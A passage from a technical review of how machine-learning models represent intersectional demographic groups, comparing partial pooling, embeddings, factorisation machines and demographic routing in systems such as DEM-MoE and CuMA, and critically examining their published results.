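Partial pooling gives a more sensible figure. If the additive prediction for the cell's error rate is 20%, and true rates vary around such predictions with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the eight results get a weight of 0.11. The pooled estimate is then about 18%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 27%. For a model that predicts ratings, the analyst would pool the average distance between predicted and actual ratings in the same way.

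An early version of this idea appeared in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018). In one of its datasets, a set of American census records often used to test income predictions, each gender group had at least 9,216 people, but dividing further by nationality and race reduced the smallest group to five. The paper estimates the largest ratio between any two groups' rates of a given outcome, such as a prediction of high income. If a group has no such outcomes in the data, the raw ratio is infinite or undefined.

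To address this, they modelled each cell's log-odds as an additive prediction plus a deviation that grows only as the data support it. This is the partial pooling model on a scale suited to yes-or-no outcomes. Because the method is Bayesian, it produces a range of plausible values for the ratio as well as a single estimate.

Foulds and colleagues tested several methods on samples 1% the size of each dataset and compared the results with estimates from the full data. On the census records, the ratio calculated from raw counts was typically off by a factor of about 8, and the ratio from the partially pooled model by about 1.4. The second dataset came from COMPAS, a system that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. There the typical errors were factors of 1.7 for raw counts and 1.5 for partial pooling, but a purely additive Bayesian model did better, at 1.2. With so few people,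 allowing for interactions can make estimates less accurate overall.

They measured how often a system gives each outcome, not how often it is wrong, but they note that the approach also applies to false positive rates. The approach could supplement audits like those in New York, where a cell with less than 2% of the data may have no published impact ratio. An auditor could instead publish a pooled estimate with its interval. For the classifier with eight correct answers, the upper limit of 27% may be the most useful number for the people in the cell, because it shows how much harm the test could have missed.

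## What can a joint embedding represent that separate attribute embeddings cannot?

A joint embedding gives a combination such as Black women its own list of numbers, so a model can predict any value for them, whatever it predicts for everyone else. Separate embeddings for "Black" and "woman" can't do this if the model only adds them together, but they can if it passes them through a nonlinear network. The designs therefore differ less in what they can represent than in how much data they need and what they predict for combinations that don't appear in the training data.

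The table compares six designs for a dataset with six attributes of five values each. There are 30 attribute values but 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations. Each embedding has 32 numbers.

| Design | Fits all four cells of the example? | Demographic numbers to learn | Prediction for an unseen combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute embeddings added or joined, then a linear layer | No | 960 | The sum of the separate effects |
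| Attribute embeddings joined, then a nonlinear network | Yes | 960, plus the network | Whatever the network extrapolates |
| One embedding per combination | Yes | 500,000 | Arbitrary |
| Products of attribute embeddings | Yes | 991 | The sum, plus an interaction inferred from other pairs |
| A sum plus a penalised correction per combination | Nearly, with enough people | Up to 500,960 | The sum |
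| A sentence about the person, encoded by a text model | Usually | None, if the encoder is ready-made | Depends on the encoder |

### Why a sum can't reach 3.7

In the invented ratings, Black women average 3.7, Black men 2.9, and white women and white men 2.7 each. Suppose a model adds a race embedding *r* and a gender embedding *g*, and a linear layer with weights *w* and constant *b* turns the result into a rating. Its prediction for a Black woman is $b + w \cdot r_{\text{Black}} + w \cdot g_{\text{woman}}$. The other three predictions have the same form, so

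$$\hat{y}_{\text{Black woman}} = \hat{y}_{\text{Black man}} + \hat{y}_{\text{white woman}} - \hat{y}_{\text{white man}}$$

A model that predicts the other three cells correctly must therefore predict 2.9 + 2.7 − 2.7 = 2.9 for Black women, which is 0.8 too low. Longer embeddings don't help, because the equation holds at any length. Joining the embeddings end to end doesn't help either, because the linear layer still applies separate weights to the race and gender parts and adds the results.

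If the same layer also takes in the comment, a rater's attributes shift the score by the same amount for a racist joke as for a complaint about parking. Letting attributes interact with the text fixes this, but it doesn't let them interact with one another. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) includes a linear classifier that lets attributes interact only with the text, by multiplying the weight of each word in a comment by an indicator for each demographic category. A slur can then count for more when the rater is Black, and separately when the rater is a woman, but for a Black woman the classifier still adds the two effects.

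Letting attributes interact with the text can be valuable on its own. In *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings*, Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020) tried to predict the next word in Reddit posts from the writer's age, gender, location and religion. Their first method learned one vector for each of 19 attribute values (including "unknown") and added a writer's four vectors to the vector of each word. Their second method learned a separate vector for every word under each attribute value, so "health" could have different meanings for young and older writers.

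They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. Ordinary word embeddings gave a perplexity of 116.0, the added vectors 116.7 and the separate word versions 107.7. The added vectors take 1,900 numbers, whereas the separate versions of 503,000 words take about a billion. But a larger ordinary model did no better, so size alone doesn't explain the gain from separate versions.

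The successful method had no embedding for any combination of attributes. Welch and colleagues tested it on word associations from eight combinations of age, gender and country, and found that adding attributes gave mixed results. On one measure, the score rose from 0.191 with ordinary embeddings to 0.198 with age and gender, then fell to 0.176 when they added location. On another measure, using all three attributes gave the best score.

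### Nonlinear networks and one embedding per combination

A nonlinear network needs only one extra unit to fit the invented ratings. Let *B* be 1 for Black raters and 0 for white raters, and let *F* be 1 for women and 0 for men:

$$\hat{y} = 2.7 + 0.2B + 0.8\max(0,\; B + F - 1)$$

The last term is a standard unit in neural networks. It is zero unless *B* and *F* are both 1, so it raises the prediction for Black women to 3.7 and does not change the other cells. With enough such units, a network can reproduce any table of ratings from separate attribute embeddings.

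It may still not learn the right table. If a sample has no Black women, the formula above fits the data equally well with or without its last term, although one version predicts 3.7 for Black women and the other 2.9. If the sample has three Black women among hundreds of raters, leaving out the term barely raises the average error.

If each combination has its own embedding, the network doesn't have to learn the interaction from separate attributes, but the embeddings no longer share anything between combinations. Training changes an embedding only when an example uses it, so a combination missing from the training data keeps its random starting values, even if thousands of people in the data share five of its six attributes. At least 62% of annotators in the doctor-patient data are the only members of their combinations. If a developer held out one of them, the model would have learned nothing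 about that person's combination.

### Multiplying attribute embeddings

A *factorisation machine*, a type of model that Rendle described in 2010 and that is common in recommender systems, adds a term for every pair of a person's attributes. With the formula in *Interaction-aware Factorization Machines for Recommender Systems* (2019), the prediction for a person with attribute values *i*, *j* and so on is

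$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle$$

The first two parts are a sum of effects. Each attribute value also has a vector *v*, and the interaction of two values is the inner product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching entries). In the invented ratings, the vectors can be single numbers, with 1 for Black, 0.8 for woman, and zero for white and man. The interaction is then 0.8 for Black women and zero for everyone else. With $w_0$ at 2.7 and a separate effect of 0.2 for Black raters, the model fits all four cells.

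*Multi-View Factorization Machines* (2015) explains that the model learns the vector for each attribute value from everyone who has that value, not only from people who have both values of a pair. The model can therefore estimate an interaction between two values that never occur together in the data. *Factorization Machines with Regularization for Sparse Feature Interactions* (2020) points out that a model with a separate weight for every pair can't do this.

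Suppose again that the sample has no Black women and that each vector is a single number. Being Black and young adds 0.4 to the sum of the separate effects, being a woman and liberal adds 0.3, and being young and liberal adds 0.6. The model's estimate of the interaction for Black women must then be 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.2. This estimate depends on the assumption that all attributes interact in the same few ways, which no fact about race or gender guarantees.

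The vectors also have to be short for this assumption to constrain the model. With six attributes of five values each, a separate free weight for every pair of values takes only 375 numbers, fewer than the 960 in 30 vectors of length 32. Most factorisation machines stop at pairs or triples, according to *Multi-way Interacting Regression via Factorization Machines* (2017), because the number of larger combinations grows so fast. A version with pairs alone would miss the earlier pattern in which every pair of attributes is additive but all three together are not.

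*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of model to toxicity ratings. A moderator chooses the makeup of a jury, for example by reserving four of twelve seats for Black women. The system draws annotators with those attributes from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and returns the median verdict. The network joins embeddings for the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups, then passes them through three "cross" layers, which multiply features together, alongside an ordinary deep network. Three cross layers can form products of up to four features, such as race, gender, age and some property of the comment.

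A standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings on new comments were off by an average of 0.90 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The error fell to 0.81 for a version of the jury model that used annotators' demographic groups but didn't identify individual annotators, and to 0.61 for the full model. Demographic groups therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, even though the network could multiply group features freely. Gordon and colleagues didn't test the model without its cross layers, so we can't tell how much multiplying features helped. They also warn that a model that shares information between similar people may draw too heavily on others' data for small groups and erase intersectional perspectives.

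Later researchers have mostly changed the network around the embeddings. Xu and colleagues used jury learning as a baseline for DEM-MoE. It often came second but did much worse on toxicity. They think sending inputs to separate experts is a better starting assumption than one dense network of products. Xu and Jurgens describe a 2025 method in which a second network generates a small set of weights for each annotator, replacing the stored annotator embeddings.

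### A sum with a penalised correction

A developer can also keep the plain sum and add a correction for each combination, with a penalty that keeps the correction small until enough people support it. Let $\mu + a_j$ be the additive prediction for cell *j*, as in the previous section, and let $\delta_j$ be its correction. Training chooses the correction that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} (y_{ij} - \mu - a_j - \delta_j)^2 + \lambda \delta_j^2$$

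Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\delta_j = \frac{n_j}{n_j + \lambda}\,(\bar{y}_j - \mu - a_j)$$

This is partial pooling, with the same weight as before if λ equals σ²/τ². If nobody in the sample has a given combination, its correction is zero and the model uses only the sum. The model therefore needs to store corrections only for combinations that occur, of which the toxicity data has 2,523.

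The match with partial pooling is exact only with squared error, one rating per person and a known additive part. In a deep network, later layers transform the correction vector, so the match is approximate. The developer would choose λ by testing on people the model hasn't seen. The usual training objective also counts ratings rather than people, so the penalty would barely shrink the correction for a group with a few prolific annotators unless the model also gave each annotator their own penalised embedding.

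Jury learning does something similar for individuals, since its annotator embeddings capture how each person differs from their groups. None of the annotator models in this section has a penalised correction for combinations of attributes, although this is the simplest way to let a large group differ from the sum of its attribute embeddings without creating spurious differences for small groups.

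### Describing the person in a sentence

A text encoder can turn a description of any combination of attributes, such as "a 25-year-old Black woman with a college degree", into an embedding. These embeddings reflect how people write about such groups, which may differ from how members of those groups rate comments.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, compared this with two alternatives on hate speech and toxicity ratings. The first marks the rater's attribute values in a list of ones and zeros, joins the list to the comment's embedding, and feeds both into a nonlinear network. The second, their own method, first passes the list through a small network that produces one vector for the whole combination of attributes. Training moves two raters' vectors closer together when they give a comment the same label and further apart when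 they disagree. Because all combinations share the small network's weights, it can also produce vectors for combinations not seen in training.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of hateful or toxic comments a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Comment alone | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| List of attribute values | 0.687 | 0.616 |
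| Encoded description | 0.699 | 0.628 |
| One learned vector per combination | 0.725 | 0.645 |
| The same, without the pulling and pushing | 0.681 | 0.634 |

The learned vectors did best, but the evidence that they capture interactions is weak. On hate speech, without the pulling and pushing, they scored below the plain list, so the gain came from the training objective and not from computing one vector per combination. Their large advantage over the comment alone depends on the text encoder. With RoBERTa instead, the comment alone scored 0.702 on hate speech and the learned vectors scored 0.710. On toxicity, labelling every comment toxic would score about 0.62. Zhang and Çöltekin broke their results down only by single attributes and caution that some groups were tiny. Non-binary annotators supplied 64 of the hate speech test ratings.

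Large language models also form internal embeddings of the people a prompt describes. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) examined these embeddings in Mistral-7B, an open model, for 169 groups, each defined by a pair of attribute values such as "Asian and Hindu" or "aged 18–29 and Democrat". Robbani correlated the distances between the groups' real answers in the Pew surveys with the distances between the model's embeddings of the same groups.

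At the best locations in the network, the correlation reached about 0.6 for age with party and for education with income, but was between 0.21 and 0.32 for race with religion. One of the model's 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between words) correlated significantly with the survey distances for all six types of pair. These results don't show that the model represents interactions, because the Pew answers are nearly additive. A model that just added representations of "young" and "Democrat" could reproduce most of the distances.

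The model also made little use of the information. When Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, the predicted answers changed by less than 2% of their average error. For groups defined by age and party, the model's own answers had an average error of 0.300, and a simple predictor trained on its internal state had an error of 0.211. Ignoring the group and averaging other groups' real answers to the same question gave a lower error than either, 0.133. Giving every combination a distinct embedding therefore does not guarantee distinct predictions. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* reports that describing people by more attributes can lower a language model's agreement with human annotators.

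### Pairs of raters and targets in SAJ-MTL

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) presents SAJ-MTL, the most recent attempt to avoid a separate component for every pair. Each pair combines the annotator's racial group with the group that a comment targets, rather than two attributes of one person. The data are sparse in much the same way as for intersecting attributes. In the paper's hate speech dataset, white annotators judging posts about Black people supplied 18,545 of 50,729 ratings, while Latinx annotators judging posts about Asian people supplied 551.

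The simplest version, all-pairs, gives each pair its own prediction head, a final set of layers that turns the shared representation of a comment into a label. Four annotator groups and four targeted groups need 16 heads, and twenty of each would need 400. The additive version has one head per annotator group and one per targeted group, so these numbers fall to 8 and 40. For a comment *x*, annotator group *a* and targeted group *t*, it first adds two group embeddings to the comment's representation *h(x)*:

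$$z = h(x) + W_a e_a + W_t e_t$$

It then passes *z* to both heads and adds their outputs, $g_a(z) + g_t(z)$. Each rating updates only the shared layers and the embeddings and heads for its annotator group and target group. For example, when a Latinx annotator judges a post about Asian people, the rating updates the Latinx annotator head, which is trained on 3,611 ratings in the full dataset, and the Asian target head, which is trained on 7,394. In the all-pairs version, the head for this pair would be trained on only the 551 ratings that Latinx annotators gave to posts about Asian people.

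Gupta and colleagues tested the additive version on this dataset and on the toxicity ratings that jury learning also used. Their baselines were a model that inserts the annotator's group into the text and one given only the targeted group. They also ran tests in which a classifier predicted the target, since in practice it may not have been recorded. The table gives F1 scores averaged over groups.

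| | Hate speech, known targets | Hate speech, guessed targets | Toxicity, guessed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAJ-MTL | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Annotator's group in the text | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Targeted group only | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

These SAJ-MTL scores come from training on each group's majority label. Training on every individual rating did even better, scoring 0.65 and 0.59 on hate speech. SAJ-MTL also detected hateful posts at more similar rates across groups. With known targets, the gap between the highest and lowest group detection rates was 17 percentage points, compared with 23 and 29 for the baselines.

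All these scores cover only cases where the annotator belongs to the targeted group, because Gupta and colleagues gave every other view a weight of zero. These cases include 4 of the 16 pairs and less than a quarter of the hate speech ratings, and they exclude the sparsest pair. Gupta and colleagues say the additive version performs about as well as the all-pairs version but give no accuracy figures for the latter. Their size comparison is also inconclusive. They report that the additive version has 18% fewer parameters, but their figure for the all-pairs model is for four heads, not 16.

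The name "additive" is also misleading. If the annotator head is linear, with weights $G_a$, its output is

$$G_a z = G_a h(x) + G_a W_a e_a + G_a W_t e_t$$

The last term is the inner product of two learned vectors, one specific to the annotator's group and one specific to the targeted group, as in a factorisation machine, so it can differ for every pair. The design can fit all four cells of the invented ratings if race replaces the annotator group and gender replaces the target. Let *z* be 1 for women and 0 for men. The head for Black raters returns 2.9 + 0.8*z*, the head for white raters always returns 2.7, and the two gender heads return zero. Black women then get 3.7, and the other three groups also get their correct averages.

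SAJ-MTL's predictions are therefore not additive, even though its number of parts is. This makes it more useful for combined groups than its description suggests, but it undermines Gupta and colleagues' claim that the annotator's group and the targeted group contribute independently. Neither of their baselines isolates the effect of the product. To test whether it matters, they could hide the target embedding from the annotator head and the annotator embedding from the target head, then compare the scores.

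The design would also be harder to apply to two attributes of one person, although the arithmetic is the same. A developer can fill the empty pairs without recruiting anyone by asking every Latinx annotator to judge posts about all four targeted groups. But an annotator can't rate posts as both a woman and a man, so filling an empty combination of race and gender requires new people. Gupta and colleagues described their annotators only by race, and suggest that later models could learn hierarchical or hidden groups to find the intersectional identities that such broad labels obscure.

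## How does routing by demographics work, and does it learn intersections?

Demographic routing uses a person's attributes to choose which parts of the network handle the input, whereas most of the models in the previous section run every input through the same layers and use embeddings to represent demographic differences. Two recent systems use routing. DEM-MoE predicts individual ratings, and CuMA adapts a language model to answer as people with a given profile would. Both outperformed most of the models they were compared with, and either design could in principle treat Black women differently from the sum of "Black" and "woman". But neither team published results for each combination of attributes, which would show whether its model learned to do so.

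### How DEM-MoE predicts one rating

To predict how a particular Black woman will rate a comment, DEM-MoE converts the comment into an embedding with ModernBERT, a pre-trained text encoder. It then appends one embedding for her as an individual annotator and another for her demographic attributes, which gives a single vector *x*.

The annotator and demographic embeddings are Gaussian. For each entry in an embedding, the model learns a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training draws a fresh number from that curve each time. A penalty pulls every curve towards a standard one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a single entry, the penalty is

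$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

In principle, this resembles partial pooling for each annotator and attribute. But Black women as a group have no embedding, so the model has nothing to pool for that intersection.

The router multiplies *x* by a matrix of learned weights to give each expert a score, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one with a function called the softmax:

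$$s = Wx + b, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The model keeps only the two or three experts with the highest weights, depending on the dataset. Each of these experts maps *x* to a vector $f_j(x)$. The model multiplies these vectors by their weights and adds them, and a final linear layer turns the sum into a rating.

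Xu and colleagues write that the number of experts equals the number of demographic groups. They probably mean the number of attributes, because the doctor-patient data have more than 30 attribute values but the experts they discuss are numbered only 0 to 6. If so, the toxicity model has six experts for 2,523 observed combinations.

Even a router this simple can pick out a combination. In the invented ratings, Black women average 3.7, Black men 2.9 and everyone else 2.7. Suppose expert 1 always returns 3.7, and expert 2 returns 2.9 for Black raters and 2.7 for white raters. The router always gives expert 2 a score of 0. It gives expert 1 a score of −15, plus 10 if the rater is Black and plus 10 if the rater is a woman. For Black women, expert 1 scores 5 and gets 99% of the weight. For everyone else, it scores −5 or lower and gets less than 1%. The router only adds up its inputs, but the softmax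 turns the sum into something close to a yes-or-no decision, so the predictions are within 0.01 of all four true averages.

Two experts with additive scores can't, for example, divide the work so that one handles Black men and white women while the other handles Black women and white men. A third expert would fix this, as would experts that compute interactions internally. DEM-MoE can therefore represent intersections, but whether it learns any depends on the data and its training objective.

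### Collapse, uneven load and the extra loss terms

An expert learns only from the inputs it receives. If one expert happens to start out slightly better, the router sends it more inputs, so it improves faster and receives still more. The others may never get enough data to catch up. This failure is called routing collapse. In milder cases, a few experts process most of the inputs and the rest contribute little.

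To prevent this and to make the experts differ, DEM-MoE's training objective adds six terms to the ordinary squared error:

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| Annotator | Pulls each annotator's bell curves towards the default |
| Demographic identity | Does the same for the demographic embeddings |
| Load | Penalises unequal use of the experts, counting any expert busier than average as average |
| Orthogonality | Penalises experts that produce similar outputs for the same input |
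| Variance | Rewards the router for scoring an expert differently on different inputs |
| Demographic specialisation | Concerns how differently groups within one attribute, such as men and women, use the experts |

Xu and colleagues introduced the load, orthogonality and variance terms in phases. They first used light penalties to encourage the router to use several experts, then heavier ones to make the experts more distinct.

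The last term measures the distance between two groups' average use of the experts. The printed formula adds this distance to the loss, so minimising the loss would push men and women towards the same experts. Because the researchers call it a specialisation loss, a minus sign is probably missing. With either sign, the term compares only groups within a single attribute. No term in the loss favours giving Black women a different route from both Black men and white women.

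The load term even discourages the router from reserving an expert for a small cell. If six experts share the toxicity data and each input uses two of them, an evenly used expert handles a third of all inputs. An average combination of attributes supplies only 0.04% of the annotators, so an expert that served one such combination would be almost unused, and the penalty would push the router to send it other people's ratings as well.

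### Where DEM-MoE did well

Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five other models on the datasets described earlier. The simplest, probabilistic matrix factorisation, uses only the annotator's and item's identities. ModernBERT uses only the text and predicts each item's mean rating. A third model uses the text and annotator embeddings, but not demographic information. The fourth is jury learning, from the previous section. The fifth is LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model fine-tuned on prompts that include a description of the annotator.

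The table shows how well annotators agreed (α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and the largest coefficient in a regression that predicted ratings from demographics. The last column compares DEM-MoE's average error with that of the best baseline.

| Dataset | α | Strongest attribute | DEM-MoE's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.27 | Age (2.06) | Lower for all six attributes |
| Doctor-patient conversations | 0.29 | Age (2.53) | Lower for seven of eight, tied on gender |
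| Offensiveness | 0.29 | Age (1.35) | Lower for four of five, but not race |
| Politeness | 0.44 | Race (1.43) | Tied on gender and education only |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 0.24 | Race (0.56) | Higher than LLaMA's |

The DICES result makes sense if demographics barely predict those ratings, since the router relies on demographics. Xu and colleagues conclude that DEM-MoE does best when annotators often disagree, demographics predict the ratings and each combination of attributes has many ratings. The third condition fits the results poorly, because DEM-MoE did well on the doctor-patient data, which have only about 16 ratings per combination, and lost on DICES, which has almost 900. With only five datasets, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

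The low overlap between annotators in the training and test data supports a demographic explanation for DEM-MoE's success on toxicity. Only 40% of annotators in the toxicity dataset appeared in both, far fewer than in the other datasets. DEM-MoE gives every new annotator the same default embedding, so demographics are the only personal information it has about them. When the researchers averaged the predictions for each comment, DEM-MoE did about as well on toxicity as the other models they compared. Its advantage on this dataset therefore seems to come from better predicting how raters differ on a comment, since its average predictions were no more accurate.

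It is less clear whether the routing produced this advantage. Jury learning, the most similar baseline, has 0.49 million trainable parameters, a fifth of DEM-MoE's 2.47 million. Xu and colleagues argue that size can't explain the results because some larger models did worse, but those models differ from DEM-MoE in many other ways. A more direct test, like one CuMA's developers ran, would keep the experts and remove the demographic information from the router.

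### Routing inside a language model

In *CUMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make language models reflect the values of people in different cultures. They argue that a single set of parameters, trained on groups with opposing values, settles on an average that suits nobody, which they call mean collapse. Their proof concerns a model whose predictions form a single bell curve. But a language model with the person's profile in its prompt can give different answers for different people, so the proof doesn't show that it must fail, and the experiments are better evidence.

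CuMA leaves the original language model unchanged and adds eight *adapters*, which are small sets of trainable weights. It uses them as follows:

1. It writes the person's attributes as a description, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". A frozen text encoder, which training doesn't alter, turns this into a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. For each token (a word or part of a word), a router combines this profile embedding with the language model's current internal state, which reflects the question. It then scores the eight adapters.
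3. The router keeps the two adapters with the highest scores and scales their weights to sum to one.
4. Each chosen adapter computes a correction, and CuMA adds the weighted corrections to the original layer's output.

In symbols, with internal state *h*, original weights $W_0$ and adapter weights $g_i$, the new output is

$$h' = W_0 h + \sum_i g_i B_i A_i h$$

The matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$ are narrow, so together they contain far fewer numbers than $W_0$. This technique is called LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

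CuMA's router receives one embedding for the whole profile, which is a kind of joint embedding, whereas DEM-MoE's demographic embeddings come from separate attributes. The CuMA paper's main text gives a linear formula for the router, but its appendix describes a two-layer network, which could learn that a profile matters for some questions and not for others.

In the main test, the model had to predict a participant's answer to a World Values Survey question from their profile. Sun and colleagues sampled 500,000 answers from 65 countries and kept one in eleven for testing. The table gives their results with Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The distance measures how far the predicted distribution of answers was from the human one, so lower is better.

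| Model | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter | 40.06% | 0.270 |
| All parameters retrained | 45.54% | 0.223 |
| HydraLoRA (routes on text alone) | 45.36% | 0.279 |
| CuMA | 50.64% | 0.188 |
| CuMA without demographic routing | 47.08% | 0.197 |
| CuMA without demographic routing or load balancing | 45.26% | 0.266 |
| CuMA with all eight adapters active | 48.08% | 0.227 |

Demographic routing raised accuracy from 47.08% to 50.64%. The prompt apparently included the profile both with and without routing, so this gain of 3.6 percentage points is in addition to any benefit from having the profile in the prompt. This is better evidence for demographic routing than any result in the DEM-MoE study.

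Demographic routing accounts for the smaller part of CuMA's lead over a single adapter. Without it, CuMA was still 7 points ahead, about two thirds of the full 10.6-point lead. Some of the lead may come from size, because CuMA trains parameters equal to 4.15% of the language model's total, compared with 0.37% for the single adapter. But size doesn't explain everything, since a smaller CuMA that trains 1.53% scored 49.02%, ahead of HydraLoRA, which trains 2.31%.

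CuMA's load-balancing penalty multiplies how often the router picks each adapter by the average probability it assigns to that adapter, then adds up the products, so the total is high when a few adapters dominate. The table shows that without the penalty, accuracy fell by another 1.8 points and the predicted answers moved much further from the human distribution. Activating all eight adapters at once also worsened the results, which Sun and colleagues attribute to conflicting values mixing again in shared parameters.

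In another test, routing on the profile alone gave an accuracy of 44.26%, but the researchers also removed the profile from the prompt, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Other ways to define the groups

CuMA can route on any attribute in the profile. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) presents a simpler design, CultureManager, which keeps cultural knowledge in separate adapters and uses a router to select one. Its tests covered five national cultures. A system like this routes on one attribute at a time, so it would give a young Thai woman and an old Thai man the same adapter.

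Routing can also work without named groups. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models together on people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies, without information about who made each choice. A router learned from the user's prompt how much weight to give each reward model, and a penalty on uneven weights kept any one model from dominating. The researchers then adjusted the router with 50 examples for each criterion a user might care about, such as humour or factual accuracy. On one test set, the adjusted system was 82% accurate, compared with 66% for a single reward model.

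This approach might discover a group that no survey form lists. But Shen and colleagues tested it with stated criteria and no demographic data, so we can't tell whether any of the hidden groups corresponds to a combination of attributes.

### What the experts specialised in

Xu and colleagues write that DEM-MoE's routing lets experts specialise in intersectional subgroups, although they acknowledge in their limitations section that its structure doesn't represent these subgroups explicitly. These statements are compatible, since a router could form an expert for Black women without an instruction to do so. But neither of their two measures of specialisation can show whether the router formed such experts.

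The first compares groups within an attribute. The researchers averaged how often each group's inputs went to each expert, then used KL divergence to measure how much these averages differed between groups. If 80% of women's inputs go to expert 1 and 20% to expert 2, while men's inputs are split equally, the divergence is 0.19. They averaged the divergence over all pairs of groups and divided by the logarithm of the number of experts. The value was highest for race on politeness, where race also predicts ratings best. But if the specialisation term has the sign its name implies, training directly rewarded this kind of difference, so a high value partly shows that the training objective worked.

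The second measure comes from a regression that predicts how much each expert is used from the annotators' attributes. The regression includes a separate effect for each attribute but no interactions. It would therefore miss an expert used for Black women but for few other women or Black people, or make it look like an expert for both broad groups.

The limitations section offers an example from the politeness data, where expert 1 focuses on women and on people who didn't finish high school. (The appendix lists non-binary people instead of women.) This doesn't mean that the expert has learned anything about women with little schooling. Suppose there are four groups of equal size, and expert 1 handles 60% of inputs from women and 60% from people with little schooling. Three very different patterns would produce these figures:

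| Share of inputs that go to expert 1 | Separate effects only | Favours the combination | Avoids the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, little schooling | 70% | 100% | 40% |
| Women, more schooling | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Men, little schooling | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Men, more schooling | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| **All women** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **All with little schooling** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** |

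The published charts of expert use contain only figures like those in the last two rows. Even the middle pattern wouldn't show whether the model had learned the intersection, because expert 1 could handle every woman with little schooling and still give each of them the additive prediction. Routing selects the weights that process an input, but the rating depends on what those weights compute.

The dataset has 506 annotators, so the groups in the example may also be very small. According to the appendix, expert 1 specialises in non-binary people, people without a high-school diploma and people listed as Hebrew. One or two people who belonged to all three groups could produce this pattern, especially since the router also receives each annotator's individual embedding.

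The paper and its appendices report DEM-MoE's errors by attribute, and separately for annotators who did and didn't appear in the training data. They don't report errors by cell, which would be more informative.

### CuMA's held-out profiles

Sun and colleagues came closer to testing combinations when they withheld some profiles from CuMA's training. CuMA's accuracy on these profiles was 48.10%, 2.5 points below its ordinary result. HydraLoRA, the best competitor on this test, fell from 45.36% to 36.24%. Sun and colleagues describe CuMA's result as generalisation to unseen cultures.

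Their appendix describes a narrower test. They sorted the 65 countries into nine cultural clusters. Within each cluster, they randomly withheld some combinations of country and attributes such as age, gender and education. The training data still covered every cluster and probably included other people from the same countries. If the profiles gave exact ages, as the Thai example does, some withheld profiles may have differed from a training profile by only one year of age.

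The test shows that CuMA can make useful predictions for combinations it hasn't seen. But a model that adds the separate effects of country, age, gender and education can do this too, and the answers to the Pew surveys were nearly additive. Showing that CuMA had learned interactions would have required comparing it with an additive model on the same held-out profiles. The results are broken down only by cultural cluster, with drops in accuracy that ranged from 1.7 points for English-speaking countries to 2.4 points for the African-Islamic cluster. This breakdown doesn't show how accuracy changed for narrower groups within a cluster, such as older women with little schooling.

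The competitors' scores are also puzzling. The single LoRA adapter reached 32.40% on the held-out profiles, which is lower than the 34.92% the original language model reached on the ordinary test with a profile in its prompt and no fine-tuning. It is hard to see why withholding some combinations would erase the benefit of training on hundreds of thousands of answers. Until someone explains this, CuMA's large lead on held-out profiles is weaker evidence than its 3.6-point gain from demographic routing.

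Sun and colleagues also averaged CuMA's adapter use for each country and found that the countries formed clusters resembling the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart of national values. These averages combine everyone in a country, so they describe a single attribute, country. The frozen text encoder may already have placed similar countries close together before CuMA's training.

In another check, different demographic groups shared 76.4% of their adapters on mathematics problems but 18.2% on questions about values. Two groups with randomly chosen pairs of adapters would share 18% or 25%, depending on how one counts overlap, so the groups' adapters appear almost unrelated on questions about values. This result doesn't show that people with similar values share adapters, or that a combination of attributes has its own route. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that eight adapters may be too few to capture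 the full diversity of cultures, and suggest larger pools or hierarchical routing.

### Different routes, same stereotypes

Changing how much a model uses an expert is a stronger test of what that expert does. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models*, did this with five open, general-purpose mixture-of-experts language models that were not designed to route by demographics. In all five, adding a demographic word to a prompt, such as changing "The doctor said that" to "The female doctor said that", changed which experts the router used.

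If the experts that respond to such words also carry stereotypes, using them less should make the model less stereotyped. The researchers gave each expert *e* a sensitivity φ between 0 and 1, based on how much its use changed with the demographic word. They then reduced its routing probability *p* and rescaled the results to sum to one:

$$p'(e) \propto p(e)\,\max(1 - \lambda\varphi(e),\, 0)$$

For each model, the researchers chose the adjustment strength, λ, and one to three layers to adjust. When λ is 1, an expert with a sensitivity of 0.5 loses half its probability before rescaling, and when λ is 2, its probability falls to zero.

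They measured stereotyping with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. A model with no overall preference would assign a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence in 50% of pairs.

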